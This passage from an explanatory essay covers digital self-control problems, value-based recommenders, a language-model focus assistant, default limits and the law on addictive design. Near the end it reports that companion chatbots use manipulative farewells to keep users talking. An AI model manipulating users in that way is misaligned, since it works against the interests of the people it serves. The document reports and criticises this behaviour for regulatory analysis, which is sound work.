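| Recommended video | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Result if she might gamble | Result if she might revise |
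|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | Gambles, gets 0 | Revises, gets 9 |
| Popular science | 6 | 6 | 6 | Watches, gets 6 | Watches, gets 6 |
| Cat video | 4 | 8 | 7 | Watches, gets 4 | Watches, gets 4 |

The popular science video is the best recommendation for the gambler because it is tempting enough to keep her from gambling. The documentary is best for the student because she will ignore it and revise instead. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform does best by recommending, each time, the item with the highest expected enrichment, including the enrichment the user gets from what she does instead if she turns it down. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. Offering more choice can do harm in this model, since a cat video placed beside the documentary would stop the student from revising.

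In practice, a platform would know much less. The method assumes that the choice scores of people's alternatives follow a bell curve and are unrelated to how enriching those alternatives are. It also assumes that a survey can reveal how enriching the alternatives are on average. The method is better suited to services where people pick what to watch than to feeds, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

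In a simulation of 1,000 users, the method gave them more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the scores. Anwar and colleagues then used real film ratings from MovieLens. The site doesn't record which recommended films people passed over, so they simulated those choices. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. The test therefore shows that the method works if ratings are free of temptation, but it didn't check that assumption.

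The method doesn't require users to predict their future preferences, so it can help naive and sophisticated people equally. It would fail if a service collected ratings at the wrong time, like the casino that asks for them at the table. A consistent user already chooses by enrichment, so she loses nothing unless the system wrongly classifies something she values as a temptation and stops showing it to her.

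Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by suggesting that platforms could let users choose at the start between the value-based system and one based on engagement. They expect users always to choose the value-based system, because it serves the self who makes that choice. But a fully naive user may see no difference. If both systems list the documentary, she expects to pick it whatever else is on the page, so she might choose the engagement system for some trivial advantage. The value-based system would have to be the default to reach her. A platform that earns money from viewing time would have little reason to make it the default, because the system sometimes sends people away.

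### Judging a visit by when the person comes back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer value from return visits instead of ratings. In their model, every visit makes further visits more likely for a while, through impulse and through value. The rate of visits at any moment is

μ + Σ [a₁r₁e^(−r₁s) + a₂r₂e^(−r₂s)]

Here μ is the rate at which the person would visit regardless of earlier visits, the sum runs over all earlier visits, and s is the time since each one. Each visit directly triggers an average of a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through value, and these effects fade at rates r₁ and r₂. The central assumption is that impulse fades faster (r₁ > r₂).

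Agarwal and colleagues' simulations use r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 1. With those values and time measured in days, a moreish visit might have a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a worthwhile one a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Each triggers half a further visit on average, so the number of return visits can't distinguish them, but the timing can. The moreish visit raises the visiting rate by 1.7 visits a day immediately afterwards, compared with 0.8 for the worthwhile one. Two days later, the moreish visit's effect is only about a quarter as large as the worthwhile visit's.

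Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both effects if the items are varied and the platform doesn't base what it shows on when the person has been visiting. The second condition is hard for a recommender that constantly adapts to its users to meet. The paper's tests used only simulated data. In one, the system learned about a single simulated user from about a million visits. A real person making ten visits a day would take 280 years to reach that number, so a platform would have to pool the records of people who behave alike.

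The estimates of what a user values and what tempts her became very poor when impulse and value faded at the same speed. Naivety and habit can both cause this. The naive user in the earlier feed example keeps coming back although every visit leaves her worse off. If she comes equally often whatever the feed shows her, the model attributes her visits to μ, and they provide no information about what is good for her. If a tempting evening leaves her with a pleasant memory, she may come back days later, sure that this time she will stop after five items. The model would then count temptation as value because its effect lasted.

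The experiment that paid people to use their phones less showed that habits also fade slowly. Earlier use, including use that people regretted, can therefore affect later use for weeks, whereas in the model, impulse wears off quickly. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term addiction. They cite evidence that people tend to stay with services that benefit them, and they expect their method to point in the right direction on average. Even if it does so for most users, it could still be wrong about naive ones.

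Anwar and colleagues, writing a year later, mention return visits as one possible sign of satisfaction but base their own method on ratings. A platform could check each kind of evidence against the other. If someone regularly returns to a kind of video that she rates poorly the next morning, the platform has reason to doubt that her visits show satisfaction.

A recommender could also decide when to stop recommending. Saig and Rosenfeld, in *Learning to Take a Break*, point out that most platforms offer break reminders but leave users to set them up, which a naive user has no reason to do. They propose using each person's behaviour to learn when to suggest a break. However, they aim to maximise long-term engagement, so their method would schedule breaks that bring people back, whether or not coming back is good for them.

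### Asking people what they came to do

Software can ask people what they intend to do and then remind them of it, instead of inferring what they value. A naive user has no reason to refuse, just as she has no reason to refuse a request to set a time limit. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a laptop assistant that does this. The user types an intention, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make it more specific. Every two seconds, the model compares the screen with the intention. If the user has been off task for at least four seconds, a polite message asks whether she would like to return to her task, and it reappears every 30 seconds until she does.

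Unlike a block on YouTube, the assistant can distinguish a lecture from a music video. Users can also tell it they intend to rest, and it then treats work messages as the distraction. On test recordings that Choi and colleagues made, it classified 88 per cent of moments correctly. It seldom raised a false alarm but missed about a quarter of the distracted moments.

Twenty-two students and jobseekers who had reported at least moderate trouble with distraction used three programs for a week each. One was the assistant, another prompted users to enter an intention and reminded them of it every 25 minutes, and the third only recorded activity.

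| | Assistant | Simple reminder | Recording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time off task | 10.4% | 16.6% | Not measured |
| How well activity matched intention (1–5) | 4.44 | 4.23 | Not measured |
| Absorption in the task (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.34 | 2.90 |
| Freedom from disruption (1–5) | 3.09 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

In an average session of about 46 minutes, the difference in time off task is just under three minutes. The same kind of language-model judgement that triggered the assistant's messages also measured time off task, so people may partly have learned to avoid whatever the model flagged. Their own ratings also favoured the assistant but were only weakly related to the model's measurements.

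Even an unreliable reminder could save a lot of time. At a moreishness (p) of 0.9, the user in the feed example watches nine more items than she wants. If a reminder stops her one in ten times when she would have carried on, p falls to 0.81 and she watches about four extra items. If it stops her half the time, p falls to 0.45 and she watches less than one extra item on average. These calculations assume that someone who has ignored three reminders is as likely to heed the fourth as she was the first, which is doubtful when a message appears every 30 seconds.

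A reminder also can't do much for someone who remembers her plan but no longer wants to follow it. We can't tell from the study either whether naive people would start the assistant on their own, because Choi and colleagues paid participants about a dollar for each hour of use. About half of those using it had privacy concerns, and one turned it off when handling payments.

### Defaults that people can change

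Allcott and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require platforms and phone makers to regularly prompt people to set time limits, or to turn on limits by default and let people adjust or remove them. In their experiment, the survey guided people through setting limits, and 89 per cent of those with access to the limits used them.

A default limit gives a sophisticated person the restriction she wants without having to set it up. A naive person has little reason to remove it in advance. Changes to the limit need a delay, as with limits people set themselves, but the delay should be short because the people affected never asked for a limit and may have an urgent reason to continue.

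The same limit would not suit everyone. About 42 per cent of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day to social media use for 22 per cent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A two-hour default would interrupt someone who happily spends three hours a day on an app and do nothing for someone who means to spend half an hour but spends ninety minutes. A prompt that asks people how long they want to spend and offers their answer as the limit avoids this problem if they respond.

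A service that turns off automatic play by default must still decide how hard it should be to turn on again. The user in the earlier example valued its convenience at 1 and lost 2 for each extra hour of viewing, but underestimated how much viewing it would add. The table compares this partially naive user with three other people who also value the convenience at 1.

| User | Extra viewing she expects | Extra viewing in fact | Gain she expects | True gain |
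|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | None | None | 1 | 1 |
| Sophisticated | 3 hours | 3 hours | −5 | −5 |
| Partially naive | ¼ hour | 3 hours | ½ | −5 |
| Fully naive | None | 3 hours | 1 | −5 |

If the nuisance of finding the setting is less than ½, both naive users will turn automatic play on. If it is between ½ and 1, the partially naive user will leave it off and the consistent user will still turn it on, although the nuisance cancels most of her gain. No amount of nuisance can separate the fully naive user from the consistent one, because they expect the same thing. Telling people how much extra viewing the feature usually causes might separate them. Procrastination could also help, if the fully naive user keeps meaning to change the setting and never does.

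A subscription could also end unless the customer confirms she wants to keep it. Suppose a film service costs £10 a month and a subscriber loses interest after the fourth month. If she thinks about cancelling in 18 per cent of months, the average Einav and colleagues estimated, and cancels when she does, she will pay on average about £46 for films she doesn't watch. If the subscription lapses after six months without confirmation, she will waste about £15 on average.

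Satisfied subscribers have to click a button twice a year, and some will miss the message. That matters little for a film service, which they can restart in a minute, but a lapse in home security could be serious. A narrower rule could pause payments only when a customer has stopped using a service whose value comes from using it. The New England gym members paid $187 on average between their last visit and the end of their contracts. Pausing their fees after one full month without a visit would have saved them over $100, assuming the clubs didn't raise their prices in response.

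Firms probably would raise prices, though, because the extra revenue that Einav and colleagues attribute to slow cancelling may keep prices lower for attentive customers. In the hotel example with equal numbers of informed and unaware guests, honest pricing would save each unaware guest £10 but cost each informed guest £5. The loss to informed guests is large enough that Camerer and colleagues' formula should include it. The measures could also weaken people's reasons to learn about themselves, as in Balzer and Young's model.

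### What courts and lawmakers have targeted

*K.G.M. v. Meta*, brought by a 20-year-old woman against Meta and YouTube, was the first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70 per cent and YouTube 30 per cent, as KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reports. The jury also found malice and added $3 million in punitive damages. In Californian law, malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, which may be why accounts of the verdict call the companies' conduct both negligent and deliberate.

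Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and Google a new trial in June. The Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that neither the First Amendment nor Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, barred claims about addictive design. Kuhl had told jurors not to consider the content of posts and videos, according to *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

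The case concerned harmful design and a failure to warn of its risks, not mistaken forecasts. Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) describes the claim as a breach of the companies' duty to the plaintiff. A warning might correct some users' forecasts, but people can believe a warning and still think it doesn't apply to them. Liability for the design gives companies a reason to change the product, which can protect naive users whether or not they believe the warning. Liability works best for severe harm. Few people would sue over the average loss from self-control problems, which Allcott and colleagues put at $4.62 every three weeks, or about $80 a year.

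EU regulators can act before anyone proves an injury. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission objected to endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and considered TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss. A preliminary finding lets the company reply and does not settle the case. The Commission was concerned about compulsive use by adults as well as children, and its finding does not depend on whether users foresaw that use. Its criticism of the time limits is still relevant to naivety, because weak limits fail people who trust in advance that they will work.

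New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving people under 18 an algorithmically curated feed without a parent's consent. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after the rules are final. Australia went further and banned under-16s from the main platforms. These laws use age as a rough proxy for naivety. This is partly justified because adolescents may be less aware of their self-control problems. But the laws don't help naive adults, and under New York's law even a teenager who uses a feed sensibly loses it unless a parent agrees. Allcott and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows whether young people are better off not using the platforms at all than using them without regulation.

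Rules on cancelling subscriptions come closer to addressing misprediction, although they usually target sellers who make cancelling difficult. In October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, adopted a rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. A 2010 law still requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges, and Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims about its Prime subscription.

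Since June 2026, online sellers in the European Union have had to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract. The button lets people who regret signing up withdraw during the cooling-off period, which usually lasts 14 days. That period would end before the film service's free month does, so the button would not help people who later regret staying subscribed.

Easier cancelling can help someone who doesn't foresee her own delay. The subscriber who loses 40p a day and has a β of 0.9 will cancel immediately if the nuisance of cancelling bothers her less than losing £3.60 would. With a β of 0.7, the threshold is about 93p, so people with a strong bias need cancelling to be almost effortless. Easier cancelling doesn't help people who have forgotten they have a subscription.

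Laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure, children and suicide. Since January 2026, California has required companies to tell users that a companion is not human if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. Since November 2025, New York has required a similar procedure and a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human. The European Union's AI Act also requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and it bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

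Few people who talk to a companion chatbot longer than they planned do so because they think it is human. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied worked after five or fifteen minutes of conversation, long before a three-hour reminder would appear. The EU's ban might cover such farewells, but someone would have to show that an extra minute and a half each day causes significant harm. A rule that a chatbot must let users leave when they say goodbye would be simpler to apply. It would cause almost no inconvenience to users with consistent preferences, since they can always send another message.

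### When the protector is wrong

Lawmakers mispredict too. *Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) cites the economist Edward Glaeser's argument that lawmakers have the same biases as everyone else and less incentive to make good decisions for other people. The blog Overcoming Bias similarly complains that Camerer and colleagues' article shows what "a government run by angels" should do but includes too little about real governments.

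Lawmakers have one advantage over viewers, because they can set a rule about automatic play when they aren't tempted to watch the next episode. People's own incentives also don't always correct their forecasts. The phone users who could earn money for accurate predictions still mispredicted their use. But their errors were small, and a regulator who guessed how long strangers ought to spend on Instagram could easily do worse.

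Critics also doubt that officials can discover what people really want. *The Paternalistic Turn in Behavioral Law and Economics* raises this problem for both people's "true preferences" and their biases. How serious the problem is depends on the measure. Officials don't need to know what limit suits people to require a prompt that asks them to set their own, and a default requires only a rough idea of what suits most people. A recommender that holds back tempting videos has to estimate what each person values, while a ban on a feature assumes that nobody has a good enough reason to want it. In *Behavioral Law and Economics*, Wright and Ginsburg consider the loss of liberty as well as whether such regulation makes people better off. The concern about liberty is stronger for a ban than for a setting that anyone can change within a day.

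Some protections remove an option that sophisticated people use to protect themselves. In the earlier pricing example, a rule that made gyms charge the full cost of each visit would leave the naive member's loss unchanged. But the sophisticated member, who relies on free visits to get herself to go, would stop going. The rule would therefore fail Camerer and colleagues' test, because it would harm the person who forecasts correctly without helping the one who doesn't.

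Software that overrides people for their own good could also be used to exploit them. To hold back a tempting video, Anwar and colleagues' system has to estimate how tempting each video is to each person. A company that later needed more revenue could use the same estimates to recommend the most tempting videos, and users might not notice the change. Someone outside the company should therefore be able to check what the system maximises. Allcott and colleagues want platforms to share data with independent researchers, mainly to study addictive design, but researchers could also use that data to examine systems that companies say prevent it.

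A system designed to help users can also misclassify a new interest as a temptation. To catch such errors, a platform could leave the override off for a random group of users. After a month, it could show people in both groups how they had spent their time and ask whether they wanted the override for the next month. If most of the users without the override declined it after seeing their figures, the platform would have good reason to think the override went against users' values. Asking only those who had the override would be less informative, since they might approve of it just because they were used to it.
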